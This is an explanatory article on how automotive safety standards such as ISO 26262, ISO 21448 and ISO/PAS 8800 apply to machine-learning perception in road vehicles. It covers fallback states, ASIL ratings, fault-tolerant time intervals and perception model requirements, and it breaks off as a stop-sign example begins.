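# Functional safety standards and fallback states for machine-learning perception in road vehicles

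## What the standards cover and what a fallback state is

Modern road vehicles rely on machine learning to perceive their surroundings. A model trained on labelled images detects nearby pedestrians, vehicles, signs and lane markings, and other software uses those detections to steer and brake. Such models make mistakes, and the electronics that run them can fail. Under safety standards and vehicle regulations, manufacturers are therefore expected to plan for situations in which the vehicle can no longer rely on its perception. The fallback is what the vehicle or a human does in such a situation, and it normally ends with the vehicle stopped.

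Engineers who design the fallback and assessors who judge whether it is good enough both work from a set of documents, mostly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). No single document covers every way faulty perception can lead to a crash.

### From a camera image to the brakes

A car is driving through a town at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. A camera behind the windscreen records an image. Ordinary software corrects the image for exposure and lens distortion and passes it to the detection model, usually a neural network. The model outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A fusion stage matches those boxes with the returns from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). A tracker links the detections over time, turning separate boxes into one person walking at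 a certain speed in a certain direction. The planner uses this description of the scene to pick a path and a speed, which the control software turns into steering and braking.

Errors pass down this chain. The tracker can usually compensate when the detector misses the pedestrian in a single image. But if the detector misses her for two seconds, the car travels 28 metres in that time, and even a planner that is working correctly won't brake for her unless radar or lidar detects her.

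*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that perception also supplies the evidence on whether the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a driving system is designed to work. A perception error can therefore also switch a function on where it should stay off.

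Unlike the rest of the chain, the detection model is trained from examples. An engineer who programs a lens correction can write down the correct result, and a reviewer can trace the code back to that requirement. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what counts as a pedestrian, so developers supply labelled examples, and the training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. In his lecture slides *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Czarnecki calls the two resulting difficulties lack of specification and lack of inspectability. Both undermine established engineering practice, which relies on testing against requirements and inspecting code that a person can follow. One of his slides shows the image features that led a network to recognise a passenger car, and a tree is among them. The network gave the right answer partly for the wrong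 reasons, which an accuracy score would not have revealed.

Czarnecki recommends partial specifications, such as conditions that any pedestrian must satisfy or changes to an image that should not affect the model's output. He would use them to generate tests and to monitor the model on the road. His group also reviewed the software part of ISO 26262, adapted 35 of its methods to machine learning, and added 12 new ones.

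A trained model can miss a pedestrian even when the chip runs it correctly and the program has no bug in the usual sense. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) attribute such errors to the model's dependence on training data, which matters most in rare conditions unlike those in the data. They conclude that machine-learning components need suitable tests and, typically, robust fallback mechanisms as well. Their example is a battery-charge estimator, but the argument probably applies more strongly to a camera, because streets vary far more than battery readings do.

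### Which standard covers which cause of harm

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, deals with hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip in the perception computer that corrupts the detector's output and causes the car to hit a pedestrian. It covers random hardware failures and systematic faults such as software bugs, and it grades its requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, the guideline part of the next edition, explicitly excludes "nominal performance" from its scope, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has failed.

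If every component worked but the model missed the pedestrian because of fog, the relevant standard is ISO 21448. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines its subject, SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of performance that can cause a hazard even when nothing is broken. Fog is the triggering condition in this example, and the model's weakness in poor visibility is the insufficiency. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much.

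The investigators may then ask why the model is weak in fog and find that its training data held almost no pedestrians in fog. A third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to this earlier cause of the same miss. It extends the two older standards to AI elements and offers a causal model for tracing an unsafe output to its sources. Hazard analysis is outside its scope, so the engineer has to take the hazards from the vehicle-level work. ISO also concedes that uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead describes a safety lifecycle and calls for an assurance argument specific to each project, so an assessor cannot simply tick off a list.

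ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover different parts of the same perception system. Skoglund and colleagues interpret ISO 26262 as covering the lens-correction program, even though it is part of an AI system, and ISO/PAS 8800 as covering the trained network. ISO 21448 also applies to any system with cameras, radar or lidar.

If someone puts tape on a road sign to make the model misread it, the case falls under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. This is the least clear boundary between the standards, since the same weakness can make a model misread a sign with tape or snow on it, and the two cases differ only in whether a person intended the misreading. In his slides, for example, Czarnecki assigns cyber attacks to SAE J3061, an earlier cybersecurity guidebook, but discusses adversarial stickers on signs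 under model uncertainty.

These divisions matter because a function can pass under one standard and fail under another. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip supplier Qualcomm analysed a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads while she remains responsible for the driving. Their ISO 26262 analysis considered unintended activation. Because the driver is still in charge, they rated the hazard "quality management" rather than assigning an ASIL, and required no safe state. Their SOTIF analysis found a hazard that could cause severe injuries. If perception misclassifies the road as inside the ODD, the feature becomes available and the driver may let go of the wheel where she still needs to steer. This is a worked example, not field data, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level. Still, it shows that an engineer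 who applied only ISO 26262 would have built no protection against this hazard.

ISO/TS 5083, which was still in draft when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024, covers the safety of automated driving systems. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) gives guidance for all industries. It classifies AI by its role in a safety function and by how far existing standards can apply to the technology.

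### Which editions apply in October 2026

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. Its successor is a Draft International Standard, a full text on which national standards bodies vote. ISO lists a twelve-week ballot on Part 10 starting on 14 October 2026, and the revision of Part 2, on safety management, is at the same draft stage. The draft exempts systems already in production or under development when the new edition is published.

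ISO 21448 is still in its first edition, published in June 2022. ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026. The new edition's scope statement so far matches that of the first, including the exclusion of cybersecurity threats.

ISO/PAS 8800 is changing faster. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO marked this one for revision on 10 February 2026 and has dropped an earlier plan to split it into a two-part PAS. It now plans a series of full International Standards under the number 8800, and it registered two parts on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements and the safety lifecycle, leaving the detail for particular methods, such as machine learning,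 to later parts. Neither part has a text that developers can build against yet, so the 2024 document remains in use.

Worked examples of ISO/PAS 8800 are only beginning to appear. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British national standards body, BSI, applies the specification to a machine-learning object detector, and in June 2026 ISO started work on a technical report with automotive use cases. ISO/IEC also has a new cross-industry series of technical specifications, TS 22440, with the same title as TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026.

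### Who performs the fallback

How much a fallback has to achieve depends on whether a human is driving. The usual vocabulary for this comes from SAE International, an engineering association, whose document J3016 also exists in a technically equivalent version as ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full, without a limited ODD), according to the roles of the human and the system. Three of the levels matter most for fallback design:

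| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The system steers and controls speed; the human watches the road and remains the driver | The human, at once and possibly without warning |
| 3, conditional automation | The system performs the whole driving task within its ODD | A "fallback-ready user", who takes over when the system asks or when a failure is evident |
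| 4, high automation | The system performs the whole driving task within its ODD | The system |

ISO and SAE International give a feature for dense motorway traffic as an example of Level 3, and a feature for a mapped and bounded city centre as an example of Level 4. At Level 3 and above, the hardware and software together are called the automated driving system (ADS).

A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one vehicle can move between levels during a trip. It also describes the role that the design expects a person to play, whatever that person actually does. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. The risk is that a Level 2 or Level 3 design can assign the fallback to someone who is not paying attention. At Level 3, the taxonomy allows the vehicle to carry out a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in its lane, if the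 user fails to respond.

Automatic emergency braking has no driving automation level because it intervenes only briefly and does not drive the vehicle. ISO 21448 still covers it, and a faulty detection by the braking system can cause a crash, as it can in an ADS.

### Safe state, degraded mode, minimal risk manoeuvre, minimal risk condition

Four terms describe what happens after a failure, and writers often use them as if they were interchangeable.

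In ISO 26262, a *safe state* is an operating mode without unreasonable risk that a system enters after a failure. The term applies to any electronic function, and for many functions the safe state is "off". A lane-keeping assistant that detects a fault in its own computer can warn the driver and shut down, because the driver is already driving the car. At Level 4, shutting down would leave the car with no driver.

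In a *degraded mode*, the vehicle keeps driving after a partial loss of capability, but with reduced speed, functions or permitted area. Czarnecki treats this as the operational design domain (ODD) shrinking during the drive, and calls what remains the restricted operational domain.

A *minimal risk manoeuvre* (MRM) is the set of driving actions that brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition* (MRC), the stable and normally stopped state in which a fallback ends.

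A Level 4 car whose front camera ices over on a motorway might slow down and continue with radar and lidar, which is a degraded mode. If the lidar then fails too, the car signals, moves to the hard shoulder and brakes (the minimal risk manoeuvre, or MRM), and stops there with its hazard lights on (the minimal risk condition, or MRC). Whether this is also a safe state depends on the risk that remains. A car stopped on a wide shoulder may well be in a safe state, but one stopped in the fast lane just past a bend may still be in serious danger even though it has completed its manoeuvre.

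The vocabularies differ largely because the documents describe different things. ISO 26262 was developed around components and functions, so its term describes the condition of a system. ISO 21448 covers systems that have not failed, so its clause on risk-reducing measures lists functional restrictions and handing over authority. The SAE taxonomy is about who drives, and it describes the state of the whole vehicle once nobody can or should continue the trip. Regulators need something they can observe on a test track, which favours manoeuvres and end positions. The wording still varies, and UN Regulation No. 185 uses "mitigated risk condition" where most other documents use "minimal risk condition". An assessor who compares a safety case with a regulation therefore has to check how each document defines its terms.

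Regulations also differ from standards in their legal force. ISO and SAE International describe the use of their taxonomy as "entirely voluntary", and ISO standards in general are not binding by themselves. They can still affect a company when a carmaker writes them into a supplier's contract or a court considers what careful engineers would have done. A vehicle regulation binds the manufacturer wherever a government has put it into law. In countries with type approval, an authority must confirm that a vehicle type meets the applicable regulations before the manufacturer may sell it. A company could in principle ignore ISO 21448 and still sell cars if it met every legal requirement some other way. Full conformity with the ISO standards does not give a company the right to put an automated vehicle on the road.

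## Deriving the safety goal, the safe state and the time allowed to reach it

Before designing a fallback, an engineer must know which events it has to prevent, how strictly, and how fast it has to act. Under ISO 26262, engineers work this out in the concept phase, before selecting chips or writing code. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) goes through that phase in order and points out where it is hard to apply to automated vehicles. The worked example below is a Level 4 car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a divided road, with nobody on board expected to drive. Its ratings and component timings are illustrative.

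### Item definition

The *item* is the system, or combination of systems, that carries out a function of the whole vehicle. It has to include at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator, so a detection model can't be an item by itself. In the example, the item runs from the camera, radar and lidar through the planner to the brakes, and its function is to keep the car from hitting anything in its lane. The item definition describes the item's normal behaviour, limits and interfaces, but not how to build it. ISO's draft of the next edition renames this part of the standard from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level".

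This first step is already difficult for an automated car. Schildbach warns that the number of requirements grows very rapidly, and may become infinite, once the definition has to allow for every road, animal, type of weather and equipment failure. He suggests restricting the vehicle to well-defined environments, which in practice means a narrow operational design domain (ODD).

### Hazard analysis and the ASIL

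The engineer next lists the ways the item can malfunction. It might brake too late, too weakly or not at all, or brake when nothing is there. She can find these malfunctions by brainstorming, by failure mode and effects analysis (asking how each part could fail), or from field records of earlier products.

Machine learning changes this list less than one might expect. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue that the usual failure analysis still applies, because any fault in a trained model produces a wrong output for some input, as most faults in ordinary software do. But they found that the standard's definition of a hazard leaves out drivers who trust a working assistance system too much. This omission matters at Level 2 but not in the driverless example.

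A malfunction combined with a driving situation makes a *hazardous event*, which the engineer rates on three scales:

| Class | Severity (S): how bad the injuries could be | Exposure (E): how often the car is in the situation | Controllability (C): whether people can still avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
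| 2 | Severe | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Fatal | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (no such class) | Very frequent | (no such class) |

Exposure is a rating of how likely the driving situation is. Driving in traffic at 90 km/h gets a high exposure rating even if the brakes have never failed. Engineers leave the likelihood of the fault out of the rating because they use the rating to decide how much effort to put into preventing the fault.

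Adding the three numbers gives the ASIL. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower, or a zero on any scale, means "quality management", for which normal engineering practice is enough. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, one gives ASIL D, three give C, six give B and eight give A. The other half need no ASIL.

Automation raises these sums. In a conventional car, a good controllability rating often depends on the driver, which is why Qualcomm's hands-off feature was assigned only quality management and no safe state. From Level 3 upwards, Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 in general, because the person in the car may be unable to control it at all.

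Two malfunctions of the example car are direct opposites:

| Hazardous event at 25 m/s | S | E | C | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car doesn't brake for a stationary object in its lane | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| The car brakes hard for nothing while another car follows | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | B |

The first rating assumes a busy road where queues form daily. Nobody in the car can intervene, and a crash at full speed is likely to kill.

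In the second event, the driver behind counts towards controllability even when the automated car has no driver, because ISO's definition includes people outside the vehicle. Most following drivers will brake or steer in time, which supports C2. But a driver who is 15 m behind, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the automated car (6 m/s²) will hit it at a closing speed of 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. That could cause severe injuries but probably not a death. With a loaded lorry behind, S3 would be more realistic and the result would be ASIL C.

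Other analysts could defend different ratings. If stationary objects are rarer on the chosen roads, for example, the exposure rating falls to E3 and the first event also becomes ASIL C. Since a change of one class on any scale moves the result by one level, an assessor should look mainly at the reasons given for each class.

### Two safety goals that conflict

A *safety goal* is a top-level requirement on the vehicle. ISO requires at least one for every hazardous event that has an ASIL, and the goal has the same ASIL as the event. The two goals in the example are that the car must brake in time for any object in its lane (ASIL D) and that it must not brake hard without cause (ASIL B).

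If the driver is attentive, switching the function off after a fault satisfies both goals, as it does for the lane-keeping assistant. The 2018 vocabulary of ISO 26262 gives the switched-off mode as its example of a safe state, though only for systems that aren't fault tolerant. Schildbach thinks the whole standard tacitly assumes that switching off is safe, and that this assumption fails for automated vehicles. They have to be *fail-operational*, meaning they keep working after a failure.

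Neither hard nor gentle braking is always a safe replacement for switching the system off. If the perception computer fails, stopping hard keeps the car from hitting anything at speed, but it causes the second hazardous event if a lorry is 15 m behind. With gentle braking at 2 m/s², the car needs 156 m to stop from 25 m/s, so if its sensors can detect objects only within 100 m, it may still hit something that was out of range when it began to slow down.

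So braking is a safe state in some situations and a hazard in others. On an empty street at walking pace, the car can stop immediately. On a motorway, it may have to keep going on a backup system until it can leave the traffic lane. Developers choose between such manoeuvres when they design the fallback. The ASILs, D for the first goal and B for the second, set how rigorously developers must work on each goal, not whether the car should brake whenever its perception is uncertain.

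An item can't always stay in a safe state indefinitely. For such cases, the 2018 vocabulary includes a "maximum time to repair", the period for which the item can stay there. An engineer who accepts a stop on a narrow shoulder as a safe state could use this limit to specify how soon someone must recover the car.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

The *fault-tolerant time interval* is the shortest time from a fault in the item to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism steps in. Within it the vehicle has to detect the fault and then react. ISO 26262 counts the reaction as complete when the item reaches a safe state or, if that takes too long, a temporary mode of *emergency operation*. The rule for a safety mechanism is therefore

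detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval.

To calculate the interval for missed braking, the engineer has to decide where it ends. The collision itself is the wrong end point, because by then it is far too late to brake. The useful limit is the last moment at which braking still avoids the collision. If an object becomes detectable at distance *d*, and the car travels at speed *v* and can brake at *a*, it needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. It covers the remaining distance at full speed, which leaves a time of

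*t* = (*d* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*.

With *d* = 100 m, *v* = 25 m/s and *a* = 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 52 m. The car covers the other 48 m in 1.9 seconds, before it must start braking. On a wet road the car may manage only 4 m/s². It then needs 78 m to stop and must start braking within 0.9 seconds.

| Object detectable at | Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Time to detect and react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
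| 100 m | 25 m/s | 6 m/s² | 52 m | 1.9 s |
| 100 m | 25 m/s | 4 m/s² | 78 m | 0.9 s |
| 100 m | 30 m/s | 6 m/s² | 75 m | 0.8 s |
| 60 m | 25 m/s | 6 m/s² | 52 m | 0.3 s |

The time allowed shrinks quickly as speed rises because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. On the wet road, slowing from 25 to about 21.7 m/s (78 km/h) restores the full 1.9 seconds, so a speed limit in rain can improve safety as much as a faster computer.

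These figures assume the worst case, in which the fault occurs just as the object comes into range. The car may have more time if a camera fails, because a monitor can detect the missing images while the road is still empty. There is no extra time when a working model fails to recognise an object, because the error begins only when the object appears. Such a miss is a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, but the distances are the same, so the engineer can use the same calculation.

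False braking has its own interval. Suppose again that the following driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. Each second of false braking at 6 m/s² shortens the gap by 6 × 1.5 = 9 m. If she started 15 m behind, the car has to end the false braking within about 1.7 seconds, or a collision becomes unavoidable. If she started 25 m behind, it has about 2.8 seconds.

Detecting a fault and switching to the backup must together fit within these limits. Suppose a monitor checks the perception output every 0.1 seconds and the backup needs 0.4 seconds to take over and build up brake pressure. To avoid reacting to a momentary glitch, the monitor acts only after several failed checks in a row. If it requires three, the total is at most 0.7 seconds, which fits even on the wet road. If it requires ten, the total is at most 1.4 seconds, which fits on the dry road but not on the wet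 one. Requiring more failed checks reduces false reactions, which helps meet the second safety goal, but the slower response to real faults makes the first harder to meet.

Schorn (2021) points out in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs* that the SAE taxonomy of driving automation levels contains no specific intervals for the fallback, only phrases such as "timely manner". The engineer therefore has to derive the time limits from the speed, sensor range and brakes of the car in question.

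### Emergency operation

When the car can't reach its safe state at once, the item runs in emergency operation after the fault reaction until the car reaches that state. This mode is acceptable only for a short time. ISO calls the longest acceptable duration the *emergency operation tolerance time interval*, and the developer records it in the item's warning and degradation strategy.

Suppose the example car loses its main perception computer in the left lane and continues on a simpler backup at 20 m/s, with a limit of 60 seconds to reach a safe stop. If the next usable shoulder is 800 m away, the car reaches it in 40 seconds, which is within the limit. If the shoulder is 2 km away, the car would need 100 seconds, so it has to slow down and stop somewhere less suitable before the 60 seconds are up.

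A modest backup is defensible because it only has to work for a limited time. A channel that fails on average once in 10,000 hours would be far too unreliable to drive the car every day, but the chance that it fails during a given minute is about 1 in 600,000. Schorn uses similar reasoning to explain why cars can have less redundancy than aircraft. A car can usually reach a safe state faster, so its designers generally plan for a single fault, and the backup can be a reduced "limp-home" system instead of a full copy of the main one. However, this leaves no further backup if a second fault occurs after the limp-home system has taken over.

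This calculation also assumes that the backup fails at random. If fog caused the main channel to fail, the backup has to drive through the same fog for the entire minute, so its average failure rate is a poor predictor of how it will perform.

ISO 26262's support for this kind of design is debatable. Shortly before the 2018 edition appeared, Schildbach expected it to deal with the fail-operational problem by treating availability as a safety property. ISO did add a clause to Part 10 on systems whose availability matters for safety, including how to operate them after a fault reaction. But Part 10 is informative, so developers don't have to follow it. Schorn, who worked with the new edition, still found its coverage of safety analysis for fail-operational systems insufficient. *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), a Chinese-language preview of the third edition by the certification company UL Solutions,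 lists fail-operational design among the topics that edition should cover.

### From safety goals to a functional safety concept

In the *functional safety concept*, the engineer states what the item must do to achieve its safety goals, without yet choosing the technology. ISO illustrates the sequence with an airbag. One hazard is that the airbag inflates without a crash, and the safety goal is that it inflates only when a crash requires it. The functional safety concept can specify a redundant function that detects whether the vehicle is in a collision. The engineer specifies the hardware only in the later technical safety concept: two acceleration sensors with different orientations and two firing circuits, both of which must close.

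For the example car, the concept might require the item to detect a loss of the object list within 0.3 seconds and transfer braking to a backup within another 0.4 seconds. It might also forbid hard braking without evidence of an object. Each requirement inherits the highest ASIL among the goals it serves. An object list that supports both goals therefore has to meet ASIL D, even though avoiding false braking alone would require only ASIL B.

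Developing to ASIL D is expensive, and it may be infeasible for a large neural network. With *ASIL decomposition*, the developer may assign a lower ASIL to each of two elements if they are sufficiently independent and each can satisfy the requirement alone. For example, two ASIL B elements may replace one ASIL D element. The reviews, audits and assessments that confirm functional safety stay at the ASIL of the original goal, and decomposition doesn't relax the requirements on random hardware failures.

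Two elements are independent only if no *dependent failure* could violate the requirement. A dependent failure is either a common cause failure, which ISO defines as one event disabling both elements, or a cascading failure, in which the first element fails and causes the second to fail. Two computers on the same 3.3-volt supply aren't independent, and neither are two control units in a compartment that can flood.

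Suppose two detectors each miss one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same object once in a million cases. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as glare or a type of vehicle missing from both training sets, both miss the same object about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. An attacker who can fool both detectors at once would also make joint misses more common.

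It is unclear whether two trained models can be independent enough. Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data alone will make the error rate low enough for a high ASIL. They recommend redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them exposes an error. Schildbach is sceptical about redundant software in general, because experiments have shown that separate teams writing the same program tend to make the same mistakes. Those experiments tested programmed software, not trained models, and different sensors may give more diversity than different code. A developer who wants the lower ASIL still needs to measure how often the two channels fail together.

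The safety goals also conflict over how to combine the detectors. If either detector can trigger the brakes, the car misses an object only when both miss it, but a false alarm from either one causes false braking. If both must agree, as in the airbag, false braking becomes rare, but a miss by either one prevents braking. With the independent detectors above, requiring agreement raises missed objects from one in a million to about two in 1,000. The first arrangement is redundant for the goal of braking in time and the second for the goal of avoiding false braking, so a developer can't claim decomposition for both goals just because the car has two detectors.

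### Hardware failure targets

Safety engineers measure the rate of random hardware failures in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Schildbach gives a target of 10 FIT for violations of an ASIL D safety goal and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. The target covers all hardware whose failure could violate the goal. If the supplier specifies 3 FIT for the control unit, an ASIL D goal leaves 7 FIT for the sensors, wiring and other hardware.

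Two further metrics assess the hardware architecture. The single-point fault metric measures how well the design protects against faults that violate a safety goal on their own. The latent fault metric measures how well it protects against hidden faults, such as a defect in the backup that nobody notices until the main channel fails. Hidden faults matter particularly in a fallback because the car doesn't use it on most trips.

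Even at 10 FIT, a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have four failures a year. Schildbach thinks the rates in the standard are generally too high for the public to accept automated vehicles, though he adds that finished systems usually do much better than the targets. Schorn asks for an average of at least 10⁹ hours between failures, which corresponds to 1 FIT.

None of these targets covers the detection model's errors. A model that missed one critical object in a million hours would contribute 1,000 FIT if its errors counted as random hardware failures. Because they don't, perception hardware can meet its ASIL D target while running a model that misses critical objects far more often.

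### Error handling and graceful degradation

ISO 26262 also recommends ways for software to detect and handle errors while it runs. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 software methods in Part 6 of the first edition, of which six detect errors and four handle them. They describe these ten as ways to tolerate faults, while the others prevent faults or find them before release. Tolerating faults matters more for a neural network because about three quarters of the verification methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them, are unusable when a person can't interpret the implementation.

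The four handling mechanisms in the 2011 edition were static recovery, graceful degradation, independent parallel redundancy and correcting codes for data. *Graceful degradation* means keeping the most important functions running while giving up others, so it is the software counterpart of a degraded driving mode. Salay and colleagues, who reproduce the table, report that only graceful degradation was "highly recommended" at ASIL C, and that both graceful degradation and independent parallel redundancy were "highly recommended" at ASIL D.

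That table belongs to a superseded edition, though many discussions of machine learning still rely on it. Part 6 of the 2018 edition appears to have dropped the grading by ASIL and to mention graceful degradation as one option among several. The 2018 vocabulary defines *degradation* more broadly, as a state with reduced functionality or performance, or the transition to such a state, and allows it as part of emergency operation. An assessor should ask whether the chosen mechanism reaches a safe state, or emergency operation, within the fault-tolerant time interval, and shouldn't reject an ASIL C design merely because it lacks a mechanism that the 2011 table favoured.

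AUTOSAR, the partnership that standardises much of the software in cars, describes mechanisms for handling errors in *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* (2022). The guide divides error handling into detection, isolation (finding the source of the error) and recovery. If the camera stops sending images, aliveness monitoring detects this. The software can then use a substitute value, such as the last known object list, while it reconfigures itself to work with radar and lidar. At speed, the substitute is usable only briefly, because the example car travels 12.5 m on old information in half a second. The guide mainly covers random faults and leaves design faults to the development process. A range check or a checksum can catch a corrupted object list, but if the model has overlooked a pedestrian, the list is intact and passes both.

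## Turning the safety goal into requirements on the perception model

"Brake in time for any object in the lane" is a usable goal for a vehicle, but developers can't train a detection model on it. They need measurable requirements that specify which objects the model must find, from what distance, in what weather, and how often it may be wrong. While deriving these requirements, they also learn in which conditions the model won't be good enough and the vehicle may need a fallback.

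### Why ISO 26262's software clauses fit a trained model badly

ISO 26262 sets no maximum error rate for software. Salay and Czarnecki summarise its approach as the principle that the risk from software failures falls to an acceptable level if developers work with enough rigour. The reviews, tests and documents that the standard recommends for each ASIL presuppose a complete specification against which developers can check each design step.

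In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki reviewed each clause of Part 6 of the 2011 edition to see what remains usable when a team trains a component instead of programming it. If the component has no specification but people can understand how it works, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them. If it has a specification but nobody can understand how it works, most verification methods no longer apply, but 97% of the testing methods do. They gave no score for components that have neither a specification nor understandable workings, which is usually the case for neural networks that recognise pedestrians.

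Some clauses of Part 6 lose their purpose when applied to a neural network. Part 6 recommends naming conventions and low complexity in code, but no programmer writes a network's weights. It also calls for developers to measure the share of the program's statements and branches that their tests have run. A single image runs nearly all the code in a typical neural network, so a score near 100% is weak evidence that the tests were thorough. Salay and Czarnecki mention substitutes such as neuron coverage, which counts how many of the network's units the tests have activated.

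Other clauses still apply but become very hard to meet. Salay and Czarnecki interpret the standard as treating every failure on the test set as serious at every ASIL, because programmers can remove any software error they know about. But a trained model nearly always fails on part of its test set. If it fails on 2% of 10,000 images, the team has 200 failures to assess, and retraining to remove some of them may introduce others.

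The first proposed remedy is a decision gate that limits machine learning to requirements a team can't fully specify. The requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs a trained model, but programmed software can meet "detect obstacles within 10 metres" with lidar or radar. Pedestrians are obstacles too, so if the car only has to avoid people, obstacle detection is enough, though it will probably cause more unnecessary stops.

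Where a trained model is unavoidable, one proposal is to require the strongest partial specification the team can write, plus a specification of the data set. But partial specifications can be hard to check. For example, a team can easily write that an upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian, but software that checks this rule first has to recognise heads and legs, which are as hard to specify as pedestrians.

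This assessment is now mainly of historical interest because ISO has since published a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning as an annex to ISO/PAS 8800.

### Triggering conditions and the four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 starts from the situation on the road. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard's chain of causes using a stop sign whose design is unlike any in the network's training data. The sign is the triggering condition, as fog was for the missed pedestrian, and the gap in the training data causes the insufficiency. The network then fails to recognise the sign (an *output insufficiency*), and the car may drive past without stopping, which is the hazardous behaviour.

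A perception error doesn't always make the car behave dangerously. If the network mistakes the new sign for another sign that also requires a stop, the car stops anyway. Engineers therefore can't tell from an error alone whether it is dangerous. They also can't choose a remedy without knowing what triggered the error, because different triggers can make the network miss the same sign. More training images may solve the problem of an unfamiliar design, but they won't make a sign visible in thick fog. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch even count a deliberately altered sign as a triggering condition, although ISO 21448 excludes attacks.

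The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. With stop signs, the four areas might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a clean sign in daylight, which the model detects reliably | Area 2: a sign in thick fog, which the model missed in tests |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a faded sign that nobody tested and that the model happens to detect | Area 3: a kind of damage that nobody tested and that makes the model miss the sign |

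Developers search for area 3 scenarios through analysis and testing. Each one they find moves to area 2, and they can then improve the model, exclude the condition from the operational design domain (ODD), or design a fallback for it. A fallback with a specific trigger is only possible in area 2, because developers must know the condition before they can design the car to detect it. They can only protect against area 3 scenarios with general measures, such as a second type of sensor or a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs.

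Some hazardous scenarios will always remain unknown (area 3). Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many older data sets, so a detector trained on them would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring vehicles in the field for new scenarios.

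### The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle

ISO 21448 deals mostly with the vehicle and its scenarios, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds a lifecycle for the model. In this lifecycle, engineers start with the safety requirements that the vehicle-level analysis has allocated to the AI system and a definition of its *input space*, meaning all the inputs it has to handle. They refine these into AI safety requirements, each of which must trace back to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of insufficiency. They then choose an architecture, build the data sets and train the model.

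Verification checks whether the AI system meets its own requirements, and validation checks whether the vehicle-level requirements are met once the system is installed. In a safety analysis, developers look for the causes of errors, and they can change the requirements, the data or the design based on the results. Monitoring continues after release, and the manufacturer must reapprove a modified model before putting it back on the road.

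The lifecycle also requires developers to tell the team responsible for the wider system if the AI system doesn't fully meet its requirements, or meets them only in part of the input space. They must list the known insufficiencies and the conditions in which each occurs. Without this list, the engineer who designs the fallback wouldn't know which conditions the car has to detect.

### The stop-sign example

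The most detailed public example of this process is *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which BSI published in January 2025. It derives requirements for a camera-based model that detects road signs for an automated vehicle.

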